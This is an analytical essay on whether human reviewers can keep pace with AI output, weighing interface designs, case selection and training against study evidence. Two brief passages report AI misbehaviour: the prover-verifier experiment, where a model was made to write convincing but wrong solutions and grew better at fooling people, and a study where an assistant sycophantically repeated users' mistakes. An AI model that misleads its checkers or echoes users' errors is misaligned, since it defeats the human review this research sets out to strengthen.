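In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies did eventually gain from computers, but only after they had reorganised work and trained people, as He et al. note. Weak productivity growth today could therefore mean that human limits will hold AI back permanently, or only that companies are still reorganising.

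Gains in one industry also tend to be hard to see in figures for the whole economy. Suppose software makes up 3% of an economy, and AI raises software output by 30% over three years with no extra workers. The economy's productivity rises by 0.9%, or 0.3% a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Economists can estimate the total gain from time savings on individual tasks, but the result again depends on the elasticity. METR (2026) discusses a calculation in which Claude cuts the time for certain tasks, with a weight of about 11%, by 80%. Total output then rises by about 17% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 10% if it is zero, the case described by Amdahl's law. In theory the 17% figure should be a lower bound, but METR thinks it is probably too high, because the savings come from specific requests to Claude and may not apply to related work.

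National productivity figures can rule out extreme claims. If AI had doubled output per hour across several large industries, national productivity would have jumped. The figures are much less useful for explaining a small gain, because slow review, low adoption and code that nobody needs would all look the same in the data. They also miss most of the benefit of free software. Even rapid growth wouldn't show that people are keeping up, since growth might have been faster with more review.

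A more useful test would take similar companies that use the same AI tools, add reviewers at some of them, and measure whether those companies deliver more software that people use.

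## Interface design: can better tools make review faster and more accurate?

A company that can't hire more reviewers can give its current ones better tools. A review tool is better if reviewers using it catch as many errors in less time, or more errors in the same time.

How much people like or trust a tool is not evidence that it helps them review well. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked their tool more and trusted the AI more did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Speed alone isn't good evidence either. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions before the AI responded reviewed its response in an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for others. They were faster with both correct and faulty responses. They may have known better what to look for, or they may have trusted a response they had helped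 to shape, and review times don't show which.

### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

If an AI explains how it reached an answer, a reviewer can check each step, but she may also take a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. An explanation that gives the page where a fund states its fee meets that condition, but one that explains why a ten-year strategy will succeed probably doesn't.

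The layout of an explanation matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each of 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school maths problems in one of four layouts. The students had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, find the faulty step.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Time per solution |
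|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Graph linking each step to the numbers it uses | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy between plain text and the other layouts probably aren't. People using the graph therefore caught more errors than people using plain text, and took about the same time.

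The result is a weaker guide to ordinary work. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because guessing rarely gets that right. But students who expect errors everywhere don't face the rare-target effect, which is the main problem for someone reviewing a good AI. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, few enough for a graph to fit on a screen. A graph of a long report could be as hard to follow as the report itself.

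### Links from claims to sources

Links to source passages save the reviewer from searching for the evidence. In Ahuja's finance study, citations and confidence ratings together let a reviewer skip about half the answers. A link is useful only if the passage supports the claim, or if the reviewer opens it and notices that it doesn't.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating mathematical functions, is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is real, reputable and on the right topic, so a reader who only glances at the link will be reassured. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the sources failed to support about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search. Newer models presumably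 do better.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which could help reviewers catch omissions, the hardest errors to check for. In an experiment, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with an ordinary tool that displayed the source text when they clicked.

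PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but they changed the drafts no more than with the other tool. The final text was about three-quarters the same as the AI's with either tool. The experiment measured how much participants changed rather than whether the changes were right, so it can't settle whether PaperTrail helps people catch errors. It suggests that people can become more doubtful of an AI without acting on their doubts. Participants may have been short of time, since they had about 20 minutes per task and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

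The list of omissions is itself incomplete. In the researchers' tests, the method that extracts claims found 62% of the reference claims in one collection of texts and 88% in another.

Software could check citations before a person sees them, but the choice of software matters. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 AI models could identify the valid references in a set of 100, half of which were invalid. With web search, the models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary program that looks up each title in a library catalogue would probably do better, though it couldn't judge whether a real source supports a claim.

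### Marking the parts the AI is unsure of

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so general warnings add little. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Marking particular passages could be more useful, because it shows reviewers where to look.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in AI answers makes people faster or more accurate. In the study, 192 people who did not work in medicine each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a colour on each word. People without marks got 66% of the questions right, and the groups with marks got between 62% and 65%.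 Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the groups.

The marks did change how people behaved. Those who saw coloured words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without marks. Those who saw a score for each step were less likely to open the sources, and they searched the web for 25% of questions instead of 34%. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking.

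Poor scores are one likely reason for the failure. They came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers deliberately kept scores that were too confident, because real ones often are. *SpanUQ* (2026) explains why better methods can fail too. Some put the same question to a model several times and treat disagreement among its answers as uncertainty. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the claim looks certain and stays unmarked, and a reader may reasonably assume that someone has checked it. An experiment with accurate marks would show how much of the problem comes from the scores and how much from the way people use them.

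### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to prevent automation bias is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Designers call techniques that do this cognitive forcing functions, a term borrowed from medicine. Buçinca and colleagues applied them to AI advice in the 2021 experiment. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them, identifying that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after choosing an ingredient themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

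When the AI was wrong, 8% of the people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those who used the forcing designs and 49% of those who had no AI. Forcing therefore undid less than half of the harm. Over all the questions, it made almost no difference (57% compared with 56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. The designs are therefore useful mainly where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

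More recent results are no better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. According to the paper's summary, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". They did significantly better than the what-if questions, but no kind of question did significantly better than asking no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants, people asked about assumptions were less accurate than those asked nothing. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's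 influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also takes time. A radiologist can form her own view of an X-ray in a minute or two, but an analyst who has to write her own report before reading the AI's version saves no time.

If a person forms her own view, showing her the AI's answer may not be the best way to use that answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a system in which the person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This system gave better results in all ten datasets. Berger's explanation is that people can't tell good AI advice from bad well enough to benefit from seeing it.

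Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the first person and the AI are both right in 68% of cases, both wrong in 3%, and disagree in 29%. A second person settles the disagreements and gets 80% of them right, so the system is right in 68% + 23% = 91% of cases. This takes 1.29 human judgements per case instead of one. The added accuracy may justify the extra work in a clinic, but not where reviewers are already overloaded. People and AI also tend to find the same cases hard, which would reduce the gain.

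### Smaller pieces, AI critics and checkable writing

Splitting an output into small pieces lets a reviewer make one judgement at a time and stop an error before later work depends on it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better able to verify and correct an AI's data analysis when the tool split it into editable subgoals and assumptions.

Splitting work into smaller pieces can make review faster, but the time spent recalling the context of each piece can cancel the saving. Suppose a review takes 60 minutes, and splitting the work into 12 pieces cuts it to 4 minutes a piece, or 48 minutes in all. If the reviewer also needs a minute to recall the context of each piece, the review takes 60 minutes again. Pieces that are each correct can also fail to work together. One part of a payroll program might correctly calculate monthly pay while another correctly calculates tax on weekly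 pay, so the tax is wrong when the program combines them.

An AI critic reads another AI's output and points to likely errors, which a person then confirms or dismisses. In a 2022 OpenAI study, people who saw AI-written criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it. In 2024, the company tested CriticGPT, a critic for code. Judges preferred reviews people wrote with its help to reviews people wrote without it about 60% of the time, and people working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

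Critics are now much stronger. An AI tool found mistakes in OpenAI's preprints that the company's reviewers had missed, and most of the problems Anthropic's scanner reported to curl were real. But neither case included a comparison of reviewers with and without a critic, so neither shows how much time a critic saves.

By a rough calculation, a critic model that flags likely errors could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a reviewer takes 2 minutes per item, one item in twenty has an error, and she recognises 80% of the errors she looks at. If she checks everything, she spends an average of 2/(0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes per error found. If she checks only what the critic flags, and 40% of the flags are right, she spends 2/(0.4 × 0.8) = 6.25 minutes. But she never sees the errors the critic misses, and a critic built on the same model that wrote the items is likely to miss the errors that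 model made with high confidence.

AI developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier for people to check. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were right. OpenAI rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier judged to be right. At other times, OpenAI instructed the prover to write convincing but wrong solutions, to train the verifier to catch them.

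The experiment gave a good reason to train for clarity. When OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer, people with little time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they had before the training. Training with the verifier made correct solutions easier for people to judge, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right. The same training produced a prover that was better at fooling people when it tried to.

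School maths is a long way from research, and two years later OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture was still barely readable.

### Which cases a person should see

All of these designs help with an output that a person has already opened. A larger saving may come from not showing her most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for choosing. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and it has four steps:

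1. Collect cases with known answers and adjust the AI's confidence until it is accurate, so that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true.
2. Show people these ratings and measure how often they judge correctly at each rating x. Call this V(x).
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. At a rating of x, it is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so its best accuracy is the larger of the two.
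4. Let the AI decide wherever its accuracy is higher than V(x), and pass the other cases to people.

The table applies the method to 100 statements, with made-up numbers.

| AI's confidence in its answer | Statements | AI alone gets right | People shown the AI's rating get right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 53 | AI |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 19 | AI |
| 60% | 15 | 9 | 10 | People |

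The AI alone gets 86 of the 100 statements right, and people who see every statement get 82. If people judge only the last 15, the total correct is 87 (57 + 20 + 10). At 45 seconds per statement, those 15 take about 11 minutes, while all 100 would take 75.

The designer must also decide whether people should see the AI's rating. Suppose half of the cases passed to them are rated 40% and half 60%. The designer can show each rating or say only that about half of the statements are true. Showing the ratings is better if people's average accuracy at 40% and 60% is higher than their accuracy at 50%. More generally, full disclosure is best if V(x), people's accuracy at a rating of x, curves upwards.

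Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements based on Wikipedia. In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with ratings from GPT-4o. People did better than the AI when its rating was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62% of the time. Outside the 33–69% range, they would have done better to follow the AI, mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement. A second group then tried several policies. The times below are averages over all statements, with zero time counted for those the AI decided.

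| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without ratings | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything, with ratings | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI judges the clear cases, people the rest without ratings | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI judges the clear cases, people the rest with ratings | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Giving people only selected cases, rather than every case with the AI's ratings, cut human time by 55% and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. None of the other designs clearly made review both faster and more accurate. Showing people the AI's ratings for the selected cases made hardly any difference.

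People look less useful when compared with the AI alone. They added 1.6 percentage points of accuracy at 20 seconds per statement, or about 21 minutes of human work for each error avoided. That much work is worthwhile for claims in a drug leaflet, but hardly for claims where an error would do little harm.

People have less to add as AI becomes more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues reused their measurements of human accuracy to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web search, Sol judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy for dividing statements between Sol and people would send 13.9% to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people judged every statement while seeing Sol's ratings, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol's accuracy is probably higher than measured,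 because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

The method's assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the rating they see was not quite true. People who saw no ratings did up to two percentage points better than the method predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. The error was too small to change the ranking of the policies.

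Other limits matter more in practice. The method needs many cases with known answers, which nobody has for corporate strategies. It also lets confident errors through, as in the made-up example, where nobody reviews the AI's 60 most confident answers and 3 of them are wrong. Finally, the participants were members of the public with a search engine. Experts who know things the AI doesn't, like the radiologists with access to patients' histories, would have a higher V(x) and should review more cases.

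### A 40-page report in three interfaces

Suppose a city health official receives a 40-page AI research report on whether to install air filters in schools. It makes 120 cited claims, and in 12 cases the source doesn't support the claim. A plain interface shows her the document with a list of references at the end. A better one shows the cited passage beside each claim. The best one also compares each claim with its passage and selects 40 for her to check, because they look doubtful or the recommendation depends on them. This selection follows usability expert Jakob Nielsen's advice, relayed in AI Guild Blue's *Design the Review, Not the Output* (2026), to show reviewers the most important decisions first. The advice is sensible, but the article offers no measurements to support it.

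The times in the table are estimates, in minutes. The reading time assumes 400 words a page at Brysbaert's average speed. Comparing a claim with its passage is assumed to take 47 seconds, the average time per statement in the first fact-checking round. The rest are guesses: 2 minutes to find a passage in the plain interface, 5 minutes to sort out an unsupported claim, and one link in ten that doesn't work.

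| Task | Plain document | Passages beside claims | Passages and 40 selected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Finding the cited passages | 240 | 24 | 8 |
| Comparing claims with passages | 94 | 94 | 31 |
| Sorting out unsupported claims | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Looking for omissions and weighing the argument | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Deciding what to recommend | 15 | 15 | 15 |
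| Total minutes | 536 | 320 | 231 |
| Unsupported claims found | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Placing the passages beside the claims makes her review 1.7 times as fast, and she misses nothing. Selecting the claims to check makes it 2.3 times as fast, but she misses two unsupported ones. In the nine hours it takes to review one report as a plain document, she could review 2.3 reports with the fastest interface and find about 23 unsupported claims instead of 12.

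Most of the time saved comes from not having to search for passages. Many AI research tools already provide links, and for a reviewer who has good ones, selecting the claims would make the review only 1.4 times as fast. Even if finding and comparing passages took no time, the rest of the review would take 202 minutes, so improving those two steps could make the review at most 2.7 times as fast.

### Faster review and growing output

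Making a reviewer 2.3 times as fast is a large gain, but growth in output can cancel it. If output grows by 40% a year, as arXiv's submissions have recently, it would cancel the gain in two and a half years. At the software company that set out to double its pull requests, the growth in each reviewer's load would have used up most of the gain in little more than a year.

Selecting which cases people review is the most promising design because the savings grow as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with Sol would cut the number of statements people have to judge by more than two-thirds, with no change to the interface. If this holds for other kinds of work, people could keep up with about three times as much output. But people would no longer take part in most reviews, so this approach depends on whether the AI's confidence can be trusted.

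Better interfaces mainly speed up finding and comparing information and deciding what to check. The health official still has to understand the report well enough to defend it and to notice if it addresses the wrong question, such as whether to buy filters when the schools could open their windows. The council then has to find the money to act on it.

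## Education: can people be trained to use AI output faster and better?

A good interface can show reviewers the right passage, but they still have to recognise what is wrong with it. Education could help by teaching them how AI fails, how to check its output, and the subject they are reviewing. Suppose a junior lawyer checks an AI's advice on a client's contract. If she knows how AI fails, she will suspect that some of the cases it cites don't exist. If she is skilled at checking, she will look those cases up instead of rereading the advice for anything that sounds odd. And if she knows contract law, she will notice that the advice overlooks the deadline for making a claim. A course can cover common AI failures in an afternoon and some checking habits in a few days, but contract law takes years to learn.

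### Teaching people how AI fails

General warnings seem to make people more suspicious without making them better judges. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Nineteen students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the others read only a short introduction.

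Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the other students, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the others. Overall, they made the right choice about whether to follow ChatGPT 57% of the time, while the others did so 63% of the time. The sample was small and the full text took only about three and a half minutes longer to read, so this is weak evidence against longer courses. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar result from Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. They urged people to distrust an AI whose advice about geometric shapes was getting worse, and this tended to lower performance.

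More specific teaching may work better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues taught 20 people which subjects an AI model handled well and badly. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would be wrong. But the study had no comparison group and used the same questions before and after the lesson. On questions about machine learning, people's predictions became much worse, apparently because they applied a description of the model's weaknesses where it didn't fit. An earlier experiment with the same teaching material did not raise the number of questions that people and the AI got right together, and people who know that an answer is probably wrong still have to find the right one.

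Knowledge of a model's typical errors also goes out of date. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least a third of the time. These accounted for 38% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, they found only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. As models improve, a course on their typical errors has to change more often and has less to cover.

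### Training people to check

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils practised judging whether a prompt contained enough information and whether the answer met their goal. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. After a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who hadn't taken the workshop. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. The 116 pupils were grouped by class according to the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability. The result also doesn't show whether the habits lasted longer than two days.

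Bad AI advice can still mislead people after longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

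*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial of 60 doctors trained to use AI, found that those with access to a model scored 71%, while those without it scored 43%. An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from access to AI among doctors who had not received such training. Training may not explain the difference, because the trials took place in different countries with different doctors. The trained doctors took about ten minutes per case with or without AI, and the AI alone scored more than 11 points higher than the doctors who used it.

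Training people can also reduce how often an AI repeats their mistakes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people told the assistant their mistaken rankings, it tended to repeat them, which made its advice worse. Training people to write prompts reduced this repetition, but their errors still spread into the assistant's answers.

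Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some employees learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while others had standard training in its features. The first group's best documents were better than the second group's best, but most of its documents were not better than the second group's. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day could also explain the difference. The experiment tested how well people write with AI, which is a different skill from checking what it writes.

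Few trials measure performance, and most of them are small and provide almost no evidence on speed. Puppart and Aru did compare how long trained and untrained people took to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, and found no significant difference. Better evidence from the workplace should come from *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), a trial at a global bank that runs until June 2027.

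### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Many evaluations of training ask people about their attitudes, confidence or intentions, but people who intend to be careful may still accept a wrong answer that sounds right. For example, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed a sample of 592 Australian adults in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, and their main measure was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions.

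Questionnaires have some value. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed 13 questions about how people check and think about AI output. People who scored higher also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. But in the French school, pupils' answers about AI had almost no correlation with their results (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

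A questionnaire can predict performance and still be a poor test of a course, because the course teaches people which answers sound responsible. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after reading the full text, but their decisions were no better. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with it more than novices did. A more reliable test gives people a mixture of correct and faulty outputs and measures how many they judge correctly and how quickly.

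### Expertise in the subject

Subject experts can catch errors that a general course on AI wouldn't cover. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with trained pathology experts, those with more professional experience seemed to rely less on the AI's suggestions. Time pressure made participants rely on the suggestions more, so an expert with a long queue of cases may lose some of this advantage.

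Experts' independence from AI advice helps only when they are right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students well, with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Experienced tutors often overruled the AI when it was correct, while people with no tutoring experience followed its advice and gained more from it. The experienced tutors resemble the recruiters who overruled a near-perfect AI. Experts may therefore need training on where AI now outperforms them, which a general course on AI errors doesn't cover.

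AI can't easily replace expertise that people lack, even when it improves their work. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education. When people then did a follow-up exercise without AI, the gap remained.

### How using AI can weaken the skill to check it

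Hamsa Bastani led the best-known trial of AI and learning. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths in one of three ways: with their usual materials, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had it in a later exam taken without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% but had no significant effect on exam scores, so most of the improvement during practice was not learning. The trial covered one school and a few sessions, and its chatbot is now old.

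People who already have a skill may lose some of it when they use AI. A 2025 study followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% in the months afterwards. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to the AI's help.

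*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects debugging, the skill most relevant to reviewing code. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which published the experiment and sells coding agents, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

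What people used the AI for seems to have mattered more than whether they had it:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
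| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked about concepts might have learned the most anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, before people who had handed over the coding had any other chance to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require even less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

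Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar limits. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, though people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to request help. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They did better with AI, but by the fourth week their performance without it had fallen by 15%.

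None of this establishes that AI is making whole professions less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to find out. Controlled experiments can measure learning but cover few people, whereas companies' records of AI use cover millions but show what those people produced, not what they learned.

### When AI helps people learn

Students can also learn more with AI than without it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. They randomly assigned students to use either the free version of ChatGPT or other resources, such as textbooks, videos and classmates. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the other group 48%. Nine students dropped out of the ChatGPT group and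 twenty out of the other, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Students gained more if they were good at writing prompts and checking the answers, while their grades and prior knowledge made no significant difference. In Anand and Idan's survey, students rated this ability themselves, but the paper later describes it as inferred from behaviour, which makes the evidence less clear. A simple list of topics in a sensible order may have helped beginners. Those who received it scored 45%, compared with 38% for those who used ChatGPT without it. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

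These results fit Bastani's if the benefit depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a concept still has to understand the explanation, but someone who asks for the answer to an exercise can skip the exercise. A teacher or employer can't tell from the finished work which of these happened. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore looked at contests that ban AI, using records of 10,419 competitive programmers. Stronger signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that elite contests select people who used AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. Employers who want to know whether candidates can check AI output could similarly test them without AI.

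### The missing junior loop

If AI can both teach and prevent learning, its effect on the supply of future experts depends on what juniors do at work. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Missing Junior Loop", an argument with three premises:

1. People learn to check a kind of work mainly by doing its routine parts.
2. AI is taking over those parts, so firms employ and train fewer juniors.
3. Nothing else will build the same expertise in time.

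Therefore, the number of people who can check AI will shrink as the need for them grows.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment partly supports premise 1. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, fixed them alone and did better on the debugging questions. But people who used AI to understand the code learned about as much as those who worked without it. Much routine work teaches very little after a while. A junior lawyer presumably learns a lot from her first ten leases and almost nothing from her hundredth, so a firm could automate most leases and still give her the instructive ones.

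The data on premise 2 are suggestive. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records of American workers aged 22 to 25. They found that this group's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies may explain part of this. A Danish study that matched surveys of AI use with administrative records found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Both studies largely predate the spread of autonomous agents, so they may understate the current effect. Employment figures also don't measure how much juniors learn. Even at a firm that keeps all its juniors, training could stop if they mostly pass along an agent's work.

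Firms have a reason to train too few people even if they foresee the shortage. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $100,000 and later makes her worth an extra $300,000 to whoever employs her. If a competitor is likely to hire her away, each firm may prefer to let others pay for training. Students who see fewer junior jobs may also choose other subjects, which would reduce the supply of juniors before firms make any decision.

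### Practice on simulated cases

The main reply to premise 3 is that people can practise on simulated work. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI to make this practice much better. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's suggestion that it could compress years of experience into months, but gives no data.

The idea has some older support. In the late 1980s the US Air Force tested Sherlock, a computer tutor that gave technicians simulated faults in electronic equipment to diagnose. After 20 to 25 hours of practice, the technicians found faults about as well as colleagues with four more years of experience. More recently, AI-based training cut the time staff at a call centre needed for each call by 10%.

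Simulation saves time because it can show people rare cases as often as they need them. Suppose a trainee radiologist reads 50 scans a day and one in 500 shows a certain fracture. She sees about 25 such fractures in a working year. In a simulator where one scan in five shows the fracture, she sees 25 in two and a half days and learns immediately whether she was right. She would still need practice with realistic mixtures of cases because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the rare-target effect). An employer that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert could use the same errors for training.

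Simulated practice is least useful where checking is hardest, as with ten-year corporate strategies, because too few cases have known outcomes. Experts who write down what they know also help train the AI that replaces them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". A large collection of cases with correct answers is excellent for training both people and models, so simulation may build human expertise fastest in the fields where people will stop needing it soonest.

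### How much training could help, and how soon

Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years after college, while leading AI models change within months. If 1,000 people enter a profession each year, become experts after ten years and retire after forty years of work, the profession has 30,000 experts. If the number of entrants halves now, the number of experts will stay the same for ten years and then fall by 500 a year. A drop in junior hiring would therefore do little harm to the supply of experts for a decade, but doubling the number of entrants today would also add no experts in that time. Only training people faster or having existing experts spend more of their time on AI output can help sooner.

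Given these time scales, it matters which skills last. Lists of a model's typical errors and tricks for writing prompts are likely to become outdated quickly. The habit of checking a claim against a source the model didn't write should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the model fails. Subject knowledge remains useful when people have information the AI lacks, have to decide what the output should achieve, or have to take over when the AI fails. It becomes less useful for checking answers to questions that the AI gets right more often than the expert does.

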